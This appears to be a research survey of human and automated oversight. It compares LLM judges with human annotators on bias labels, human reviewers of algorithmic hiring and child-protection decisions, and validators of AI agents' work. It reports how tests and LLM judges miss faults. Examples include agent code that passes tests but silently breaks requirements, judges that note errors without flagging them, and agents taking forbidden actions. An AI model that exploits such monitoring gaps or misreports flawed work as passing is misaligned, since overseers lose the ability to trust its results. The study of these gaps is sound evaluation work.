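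The model's labels had weaknesses that do not show up in these averages. Every version of the two language models tested flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points, although there were too few such comments to affect the overall scores. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident in their errors, making 11% to 30% of them with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A pipeline that asks people to review only low-confidence cases would miss more of the errors from classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels.

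Other recent studies compare LLM judges with people directly, and most find that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), which tests chatbots for social bias over several turns of conversation, agreement was 0.74 among the annotators and 0.79 between their majority label and the judge. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and two of the researchers agreed on 94% of labels for stereotyping, and most disagreements were over borderline cases in longer texts.

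An AI judge's accuracy depends on what it has to look for. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), four people and two AI judges assessed 100 stories for gender bias. The AI judges matched the human majority on 82% and 86% of stories when deciding which character had higher status, but on only about 69% when deciding who the main character was. Their accuracy was consistent, varying by only one to three percentage points across four repeated runs.

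Numerical ratings show a similar pattern. *AccessEval* (2025), a test of disability bias, found correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between human ratings and those of three models. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that its automated judge behaved like the average human rater but used more of the scale. People gave higher scores than the judge to answers the judge considered mild, and slightly lower scores to those it considered severe. Flagging every answer above a fixed score would therefore catch different answers depending on whether people or the judge did the scoring, even if both ranked the answers identically.

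The worst result came from *CoBia* (2025), where a judge called Granite barely agreed with human annotators (kappa of 0.10). When people followed instructions written for two other judges, those with the same instructions agreed moderately with one another (0.54 and 0.55), and agreed more with the judge whose instructions they had. This suggests that definitions matter as much as ability, and that some of the apparent difference between people and machines may be a difference between two definitions of bias.

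Showing people the judge's reasoning can also change their judgments. In a second round of *DyMT-ESB*, annotators reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, this time seeing its label and explanation. Agreement between the human majority and the judge rose from 0.79 to 0.97 when it included the labels annotators now found acceptable. The annotators may have noticed something they had missed, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded them. The results don't distinguish between these possibilities, and the researchers warn against treating 0.97 as independent agreement. A company that wants an independent second opinion should collect human labels before showing annotators the judge's output.

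These studies give little evidence that people are generally better than models at applying a written definition of bias. They also cannot show that models are better than people, because human labels serve as the answer key. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that models can supply training labels, but that people remain essential for evaluation. Someone still has to choose the definition and the panel, and checking whether the model follows them requires a small set of human labels.

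### The alternative annotator test

A company with such a set still needs a rule for deciding whether a model may label the rest. An accuracy of 80% could be poor on an easy task and excellent on one where people themselves match the majority only 75% of the time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each annotator in turn. The test works as follows:

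1. At least three people and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. Set one person aside. On each item, check whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
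5. Repeat this for every annotator, correct for having run several tests, and count how many the model beats. If it beats at least half, it may replace human annotators.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label 100 interview notes. On one note, Ana chooses "biased" while Ben, Carla and the model choose "not biased". To score Ana against the model, each is compared with Ben and Carla. The model agrees with both and Ana with neither, so the model wins that note. Over all 100 notes, the model does at least as well as Ana on 88, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 84. Both counts include the 72 ties. With an allowance of 0.1, the model passes if its 0.88 is significantly above 0.84 − 0.10 = 0.74. It passes, because a result at least this strong would have a probability of only about 0.005 if the true difference were exactly at the limit.

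If the two figures were swapped, the model would pass only if 0.84 were significantly above 0.78. It would fail with 100 notes (a probability of about 0.13) but beat Ana with 400 (about 0.01), before the correction for several tests. So a model can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. The allowance deliberately accepts a small loss of quality in exchange for cheaper labels, but a company might not accept that trade if the labels concern discrimination.

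Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but success varied within datasets. When the models rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, all of them passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities. The qualities that models struggled to rate often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

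Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal model by their test always predicts the annotators' majority vote. This matters especially for bias, because if only one annotator in six recognises an insult, the ideal model will call it harmless. For subjective tasks, they suggest a version of the test that gives more weight to minority opinions. They also warn that anyone could make a model look good by comparing it with careless annotators, so researchers should report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

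*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for datasets in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's and measures how agreement changes. The model passes if it is statistically clear that disagreement grows by less than 10%. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so any fall in agreement must be less than 0.04.

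The tests covered 18 models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The pass rate rose to 47% when each model used the prompt that suited it best. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on a dataset of hate speech with the standard prompt.

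An overall pass can hide a lack of evidence for a particular group of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators and let each model use its best prompt. When they ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only the fairly small Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three models failed among Latinx annotators. A fail means that the data were not enough to show the model was good enough, not that it was worse than a person.

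### Bias bounties

Annotators can label only what someone gives them. In a bias bounty, outsiders look for problems themselves, much like the people software companies pay for finding security holes. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth designed a version in which people propose improvements and an algorithm accepts or rejects them (*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, 2022).

A participant submits a group, such as applicants over 50 returning from a career break, and a model that is supposed to work better for that group. The algorithm tests the proposed model and the current one on the group's data. If the proposed model makes fewer errors, the algorithm uses it for members of the group and keeps the current model for everyone else. If a later change makes an earlier group worse off, the algorithm sends that group's cases back to the version that worked better for it.

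Suppose the group makes up 5% of applicants, and the proposal cuts its error rate from 30% to 20%. The overall error rate then falls by

0.05 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.005

or half a percentage point. Because error cannot fall below zero, an algorithm that accepts only changes at least this large can make no more than 200 of them. The process therefore has to end, either with a model as accurate as the data allow or when participants can find nothing more to improve. Nobody's accuracy has to suffer along the way, so this kind of unfairness can be fixed without a trade-off between groups.

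People use what they know about who might be badly served, and the algorithm protects the company from mistaken or self-interested claims. But the algorithm can only measure errors against the labels in the data. If those labels reflect recruiters' neglect of a group, it will find no error when a participant points this out. The proposals also don't have to come from people. An AI agent could submit thousands of groups, and people would then be worth paying only for the ones it missed.

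The company also has to act on what participants find. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes criticism that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to use the results. The critics want communities to own the bounties so that the bounties address the needs of queer people in particular, and they want outside incentives for companies to put time into fixing the problems.

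### InsideOut, an automated reviewer of bias

Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, automate both the detection of bias and its correction, which makes their system a small working example of the fairness agents that Vakali and Dimitriadis propose. They asked five language models to write interviews between a reporter and local people in ten countries. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then decided whether the reporter sounded like an outsider to the interviewee's culture. From its answers they calculated three measures:

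- the percentage of scripts for each country in which the reporter sounds like an outsider;
- the standard deviation of those percentages across the ten countries;
- the gap between the US percentage and the average of the other nine.

The reporter sounded like an outsider in 5% to 21% of the US scripts, depending on the model, and in 73% to 94% of those set in Papua New Guinea. The reporter often asked Americans about their values and people elsewhere about their traditions.

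In a small check of the judge, two student volunteers each labelled 100 scripts by GPT-4o. Agreement between the students was 0.60, and agreement among the students and the judge was 0.53. Wan and colleagues had tried seven models as judges and chosen the one that agreed best with the students, so 0.53 probably overstates the judge's reliability slightly. The other six scored between −0.16 and 0.38, so a different choice of judge could have changed the findings considerably.

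Wan and colleagues then had AI agents criticise and rewrite the scripts. Their most elaborate method, tested on GPT-4o, cut the standard deviation from 22.6 to 5.2, a 77% reduction in bias by that measure. It did so by making the reporter sound like an outsider in most scripts, including the US ones. The share of US scripts with an outsider reporter rose from zero to 80%, and the average across the ten countries rose from 55% to 92%.

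This result may be reasonable, since a reporter who assumes nothing could be fairer to everyone. It could also mean that readers in all ten countries now get duller interviews that treat their culture as foreign. The scores cannot distinguish these outcomes, because a system that wrote every script as an outsider would get a perfect zero on the second and third measures. The students labeled whether a reporter sounded like an outsider, not whether the people interviewed would mind.

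## People as reviewers of unfair decisions

A reviewer of decisions sees a recommendation about one person and can accept or change it. In the hiring example, the model recommends rejecting an applicant, and a recruiter reads the application and decides whether to agree. Unlike an annotator, the reviewer determines what happens to the applicant.

Taking cases one at a time makes some unfairness hard to see. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, the two groups are equally qualified, and the model makes these recommendations:

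| Applicants | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly suitable | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Borderline | 20 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Clearly unsuitable | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All | 50 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

The ratio of the selection rates is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. But a recruiter could find a sound reason for every recommendation, because each borderline applicant has something in their favour and something against them. For example, the model rejects a woman who has been out of work for two years, which a recruiter could justify because recent experience matters for this job, but it recommends a man with a similar gap who has excellent references.

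If the model treated borderline men and women alike, a gap as large as 20 recommendations for men against 8 for women would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so the pattern is fairly clear to anyone who counts. But a recruiter who handles a tenth of the applications would typically see the model recommend two of four borderline men and one of four borderline women, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers who don't count can still narrow the gap by correcting individual mistakes, if those mistakes are recognisable and fall mainly on one group.

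### Child-protection workers in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can do this comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which reports of neglect or maltreatment to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the report, on a scale from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the tool labels the case mandatory, and a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

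After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros instead of real information, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

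Workers noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they looked into, but in only 15% of the others. This suggests the workers had picked up real signs of risk.

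They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. This may be partly due to the supervisor's approval, which made it harder to dismiss a high score than to act on a low one.

A second group of researchers reported that workers had reduced the tool's racial disparity. After the county sent them corrected data, they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) and reached the same main conclusion. The table shows the share of children whose cases went to investigation, leaving out reports where workers had no choice.

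| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The workers' gap was far smaller than the tool's would have been, but almost the same as before the tool was introduced, so they did more to prevent a new disparity than to reduce an old one. The hypothetical rule would also have led to investigations of more children overall (58%), so its threshold may explain part of its larger gap. But the ratio between the groups' rates was also smaller for the workers, at 1.16 compared with 1.36.

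A smaller gap doesn't show that the workers made better decisions. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers using it, but in the corrected analysis it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They add that an investigation can affect whether a child is later removed from home, which is one of the outcomes the tool predicts.

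*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in another US county, gives stronger evidence that such a tool can help. Teams of child-protection workers could see a similar score for a random selection of reported families (total sample 4,681) and were free to ignore it. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

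The law ruled out a trial of the algorithm acting alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed. They concluded that workers using the tool probably did better than the algorithm alone would have on both child safety and fairness, and that they protected Hispanic and low-income families from excessive investigation. The tool, in turn, seems to have led workers to investigate fewer Black children with low risk scores. This last result is tentative because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

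### Experiments with biased recommendations

People have done worse as reviewers in hiring experiments. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the US chose candidates for 16 occupations. Each time, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. A simulated AI recommended candidates, and the researchers controlled its racial bias.

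After exclusions, 1,526 choices remained. The table shows results for well-paid jobs. Because participants picked three people, they nearly always had to choose either two white candidates or two from the other group.

| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
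| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people were even-handed without AI recommendations but adopted whatever bias the AI had. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in response to some of them. People followed severe bias about 90% of the time, and the article takes the fact that they didn't always follow it as a sign that noticing bias isn't enough to cancel it. Ordinary variation in people's preferences could also explain the other 10%.

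The bias was almost impossible to spot from any single case because the candidates were equally good, so a participant who used the AI's suggestion to break the tie misjudged neither of them. Each participant saw only four sets of candidates, and at most one of those came with severe bias in a given direction. The experiment shows that reviewers may not notice bias between equally good candidates. It doesn't test whether they would catch an AI recommending someone unsuitable, because the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate.

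The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people who knew about the bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

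One group of 460 professionals had no AI. Another 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and showed them what it favoured.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Their own preferences affected their choices to about the same extent in all three groups.

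Participants often overrode the AI, so blind obedience does not explain this result. They chose an applicant whose overall grade was two points better than the other's only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. They overrode the AI no more often when it discriminated, just as the judge in Mohammadi's simulation flagged faulty and sound runs at the same rate.

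The incentives may have contributed, since the professionals earned money for picking high performers and nothing for correcting discrimination. But many real jobs have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

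### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, studied recruiters doing their ordinary work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya is employed. For each vacancy, an algorithm recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can look through these recommendations first or go straight to their own search. They then contact about 20 people. The system hides candidates' names, photos and gender.

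The data cover 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a form of the disparate impact ratio, dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share of men.

The researchers calculated what would have happened if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to contact, taking its top-ranked candidates and contacting as many as the recruiter did.

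| Who chooses | Vacancies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (hypothetical) | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 37,070 | 0.854 |

The combination appears to be best, but recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, partly according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may therefore reflect different kinds of job. The kind of job affects the ratio because the ratio counts everyone in the database, whatever their occupation. A recruiter looking for an electrician will contact few women even if impartial, because 81% of the electricians' CVs belong to men.

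The comparison between recruiters and the algorithm is sounder because it uses the same vacancies. In the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the ratio was 0.710 for the algorithm's top candidates and 0.854 for the candidates recruiters contacted. Among those recruiters chose from the recommended list, it was 0.791. Recruiters improved the balance both by choosing from the list and by searching beyond it.

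It isn't clear how recruiters improved the balance with gender hidden. They may have been aiming for variety, or may have seen merits in women's CVs that the algorithm undervalued. The balance was better among candidates who had received more attention. Among recommended candidates, the ratio was 0.650 for those whose summaries recruiters saw, 0.743 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.791 for those they contacted. Candidates on the more balanced lists were about as likely to respond positively as those on the less balanced ones. The balance also improved over the 27 months when recruiters used the recommendations, so they showed no sign of growing careless with routine.

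### What separates the successes from the failures

Three possible explanations are information that the model lacked, experience and freedom to override. The five studies compare as follows:

| Setting | What reviewers knew that the model didn't | Experience | Free to override? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | The phone call, and the correct records during the fault | Professionals who had done the job without the tool | Yes, with approval for the highest scores | Caught many scores that were too low; smaller racial gap than the tool alone |
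| Child-protection trial | Details of the current report | Professionals | Yes | Probably better than the tool alone |
| Danish recruiting | Little, but they could search for other candidates | Professionals | Yes | Better gender balance than the algorithm |
| US hiring experiment | Nothing | Varied | Yes | Adopted the AI's bias |
| Joint Research Centre experiment | Nothing | Professionals | Yes | Followed fair and discriminatory AI equally |

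Reviewers need the freedom to override a decision in order to correct it, but that freedom cannot explain the differences, because reviewers had it in all five settings. Experience isn't enough either, since the European professionals resisted the discriminatory AI no more than the fair one. Learning to interpret the raw records without a score may help, though. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the Allegheny workers had done this before the score was introduced, and question whether workers hired later would do as well.

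The explanation that best fits the results is that reviewers help when they have information the tool lacks. During the fault, a worker could open a family's file and find a history that the tool had counted as zero. The European professionals saw only the facts that the AI used, so they could add only their own opinion of how much each fact should count. Grimon and Mills likewise found signs that their tool let workers concentrate on what it didn't cover, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

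The explanation is tentative because the studies differ in other ways and none varied only the information people had. The child-protection workers made real decisions about children, and in the trial they discussed each case in teams of about five. The participants in the US experiment had four minutes and nobody to consult. Being fairer than the AI when deciding without it is clearly not enough, because those participants were almost perfectly even-handed until they saw its recommendations.

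If reviewers' advantage comes from having more information, it could shrink as models receive more of that information. The Allegheny tool was a statistical model that could not use what a caller said. A current language model could read notes of the call along with the family's file, and a worker would then have less to add.

### Rerunning the model with the person's attributes changed

An automated check can look for unfairness in single decisions too. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes an audit that scores each applicant twice, first as they are and then with their sex, race and age group changed to those of the better-treated group:

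shift = original score − score with the attributes changed

If the second score falls on the other side of the cut-off, the attributes decided the outcome. In one case, the model rejected an applicant with a score of 28.1, but she scored 66.3, enough to advance, when the attributes were changed. The audit also lists each attribute's contribution: −9.8 points for sex, −7.2 for age and −4.5 for race. These add up to only 21.5 points of the 38-point difference, presumably because the list comes from a simpler approximation of the model. A reviewer who relied on the list would underestimate how much the attributes affected the score.

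Barach tested the audit on a model he had trained on US census data, with a high income standing in for a successful application. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the people whom the model had rejected because of these attributes, while choosing reviews by group membership would find 6%. But the company doesn't need to rank decisions by the size of the shift, because the audit has already calculated which rejections would be reversed. Those make up 0.9% of all decisions and, by the audit's definition, cover every harmed applicant.

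For this kind of unfairness, an audit has a clear advantage over a person because it can rerun the same application under another name. A recruiter reading one application cannot tell whether the model would have treated that person differently. If a real model had made the recommendations in the US hiring experiment, swapping the names and other signs of race would have exposed a severe bias immediately.

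The audit finds only the influence of the attributes it changes. When Barach reversed every decision it flagged, the selection ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.80. The model was also using education and working hours, which differ between men and women in the data. The audit would also have missed the Allegheny fault. Changing a child's race and running the tool again would have left the false zeros in place, so the two scores could have matched even though both were wrong.

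The audit is therefore suited to checking every decision for the direct effect of race or sex, and reviewers are suited to looking for facts that are wrong or missing. Barach also recommends sending flagged cases to a person instead of reversing them automatically. That person would know what to look for, unlike the participants in the US experiment.

### When nobody knows the unbiased outcome

Proving that a reviewer made a biased decision requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this is often impossible. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. But legal cases often concern a single decision, which is rarely enough to show that a reviewer relied too heavily on a machine.

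Statistics across many decisions don't settle whether those decisions are fair either. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's. If the company that made the AI system has set a minimum of 80%, the selection is unfair by that standard. The employer may still consider it fair, and with so few applicants, interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. A court might apply a third standard, because EU discrimination law has relied less on fixed statistical thresholds than on context and judges' intuition.

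An employer can choose its own definition of fairness, but a court doesn't have to accept it. A reviewer may therefore follow the employer's instructions correctly and still approve a decision that a court later finds discriminatory.

Researchers can test for unequal treatment without knowing the right outcome of any case. Wilson and colleagues did this by giving equally good work histories to candidates of different races. Nobody had to decide which candidate deserved the interview, because a consistent preference for one race was enough to show unequal treatment. A company could test its own reviewers similarly by giving different recruiters the same application under different names and comparing how often they accept each version.

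A test that changes just the name on an application covers only part of what the law may forbid. A recruiter who rejects everyone with a long career break would pass it, because changing the name wouldn't change the decision, even though the rule excludes more women than men. Someone still has to decide whether the job justifies the rule.

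## People as validators of an agent's results

An outcome validator examines finished work and decides whether it is what the client wanted. Tests can answer only part of that question, because they cover only the requirements that someone wrote tests for. Suppose the company's agent delivers its hiring model and reports that every test passed. The model loads, gives each application a score from 0 to 100 and predicts past hiring decisions well. But it has a silent defect, because the agent's code skips every part-time job. The recruiters had asked for part-time work to count as experience, and nobody wrote a test for this.

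Anyone who notices the missing jobs has outperformed those tests. Whether validators are worth paying depends on how often they notice such faults and whether a better automated check would have caught them.

### Code that passes its tests

Open-source software is good for comparing tests with human reviewers because every project has maintainers who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes by AI agents. Of these, 265 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems that users reported. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

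The maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. With this adjustment, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without it, the difference was 35 points.

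Some rejected changes failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. An agent or an LLM judge that knew the conventions might deal with many of the badly written ones, so these rejections reveal gaps in the tests without showing that only a person could fill them. METR similarly notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

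One validator's rejection is fairly weak evidence that a piece of work is bad. The 68% figure means that the maintainers turned down almost a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted, although they rated about 85% of these changes as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable. METR attributes this partly to subjective judgement about the finishing touches.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI notes that the tests that come with an open-source change may reject other valid solutions, because the developers wrote them to check that particular change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

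### An ordering agent with a disconnected check

*Catching One in Five* describes a much larger gap between an automated check and human review. The software company Lumivate runs an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. It tested the agent for a Singapore coffee brand, using simulated customers who wrote in English or Mandarin. An LLM judge graded each conversation, and a separate automated gate decided whether it counted as a failure.

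In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring fault patterns, and the automated system had captured two of them. The batch mentioned earlier, where the gate flagged nothing and people confirmed 23 defects, contained 100 conversations. The batches appear to overlap, so the system may have captured the two patterns through the judge's log of low scores rather than through the gate.

The judge had in fact noticed a great deal. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and the gate still failed none of them. Two design decisions explain this:

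- The judge could give scores only for understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's tone of voice and personalising replies. It had no category for errors in the shopping cart or for orders placed without clear confirmation. Of 114 notes about such errors, 113 ended up under tone of voice.
- The gate never read the judge's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

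In one test scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the items in the cart against the allergy. A judge that grades only the tone of the last reply would not detect that the agent had skipped this check. Reviewers eventually confirmed 30 fault patterns, and the judge had no category for half of them.

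Much of the human advantage here therefore arose because the judge's notes were not connected to the gate, and nobody has measured how much would remain if they were. Connecting them would have stopped 125 of the 220 conversations, but the researchers did not compare the notes with defects that people had confirmed. Some of the notes were probably false alarms. Two annotators labelled a sample of 80 conversations, and at least one of them found a defect in 16 (20%), while the judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220. Unless the sample had unusually few defects, either many notes were wrong or both annotators missed many defects.

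*Catching One in Five* predicts that adding the missing categories would mostly correct the labels. To catch more of the faults that develop over several turns, the judge would also need to see how the cart and the pending order had changed. The researchers leave that experiment to others. Human review also served as the answer key, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects in the larger batch. Human suspicions need checking too. In a third batch, a sceptical second reviewer tried to refute each of 147 suspected issues, and only 85 survived.

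### Automated checks with full evidence

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, provides a better test of what automated checks can do. She used a simulated hospital records system in which agents look up results and order tests and drugs. She took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a dose ten times too high. Judges that saw only the final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, as in Mohammadi's refund study.

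With the full record of each run, they did much better. Ghafouri compared the majority verdict of six LLM judges with a checker that applied fixed rules to the patient's records:

| Planted error | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Ordered under the wrong code | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported a value from the records | 70% | 35% |
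| All eight kinds of error | 71% | 87% |

The two methods missed different faults, and together they caught 97%. Ghafouri did not test human reviewers, but a reviewer who caught every remaining fault would have added only three percentage points of recall, or about 12 faults. The methods may miss a larger share of real faults, because Ghafouri planted only errors of known kinds.

Some judges also detected an error without acting on it, much as the ordering agent's gate did. In nine of 40 reviewed verdicts that wrongly passed a misreported value, the judge's written explanation identified the contradiction with the records. Despite being tuned for medicine, MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

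The judges wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of correct runs. These false alarms leave more work for people, unless something else separates them from the real faults. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be right, rising to about 63% if 5% of runs were faulty.

People have validated model critics' findings before. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out bugs in code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

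People also judge specific accusations well, as Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Claw-Eval* when an LLM judge disagreed with a rule-based grader. Claw-Eval tests agents on office work and similar tasks, and forbids certain actions, such as emailing someone the task never authorised or closing a support ticket while the problem remains unsolved. The grader caught 27 violations across five models. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, missed 12 of them, although it had read the whole conversation, including the agent's actions, and the grader's source code. When it was also given the server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

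Two doctoral students then reviewed the 12 disputed cases without knowing which system had flagged them. They agreed with the rules every time. So people outperformed the LLM judge, but the rules had already caught these violations at almost no cost. The students also had an easier task than most validators, because they knew which possible violation to look for. The study does not show how many of the 27 they would have found by reading the logs unprompted, or how many violations the rules missed.

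Ye and colleagues had to write 125 rules in advance, one for each forbidden action. Where nobody has written rules, an LLM judge can often replace a person for the basic task of deciding whether an agent succeeded. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 attempts by agents at smartphone tasks. Pairs of human annotators agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time, and the best LLM judge matched the final human label 90.9% of the time. These figures are not strictly comparable, because annotators discussed their disagreements before settling the final label, but they suggest that a second person would add little that a good LLM judge couldn't on tasks of this kind.

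### Programmers looking for silent defects

People are therefore most likely to outperform automated checks on requirements that the checks leave out. To test how well people do on these, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 participants with at least basic Python skills work with a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed its checks in two. In the other two, it passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

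Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The automated checks caught none, because the researchers had designed the defects to pass them, so every defect a participant fixed counts as added recall. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases:

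| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automated checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28. The largest loss came early, because many people reran the supplied example or just asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, which added up a gym member's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example may not expose this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund does, because the total should be zero. Five participants produced evidence of a defect but did not see what it meant.

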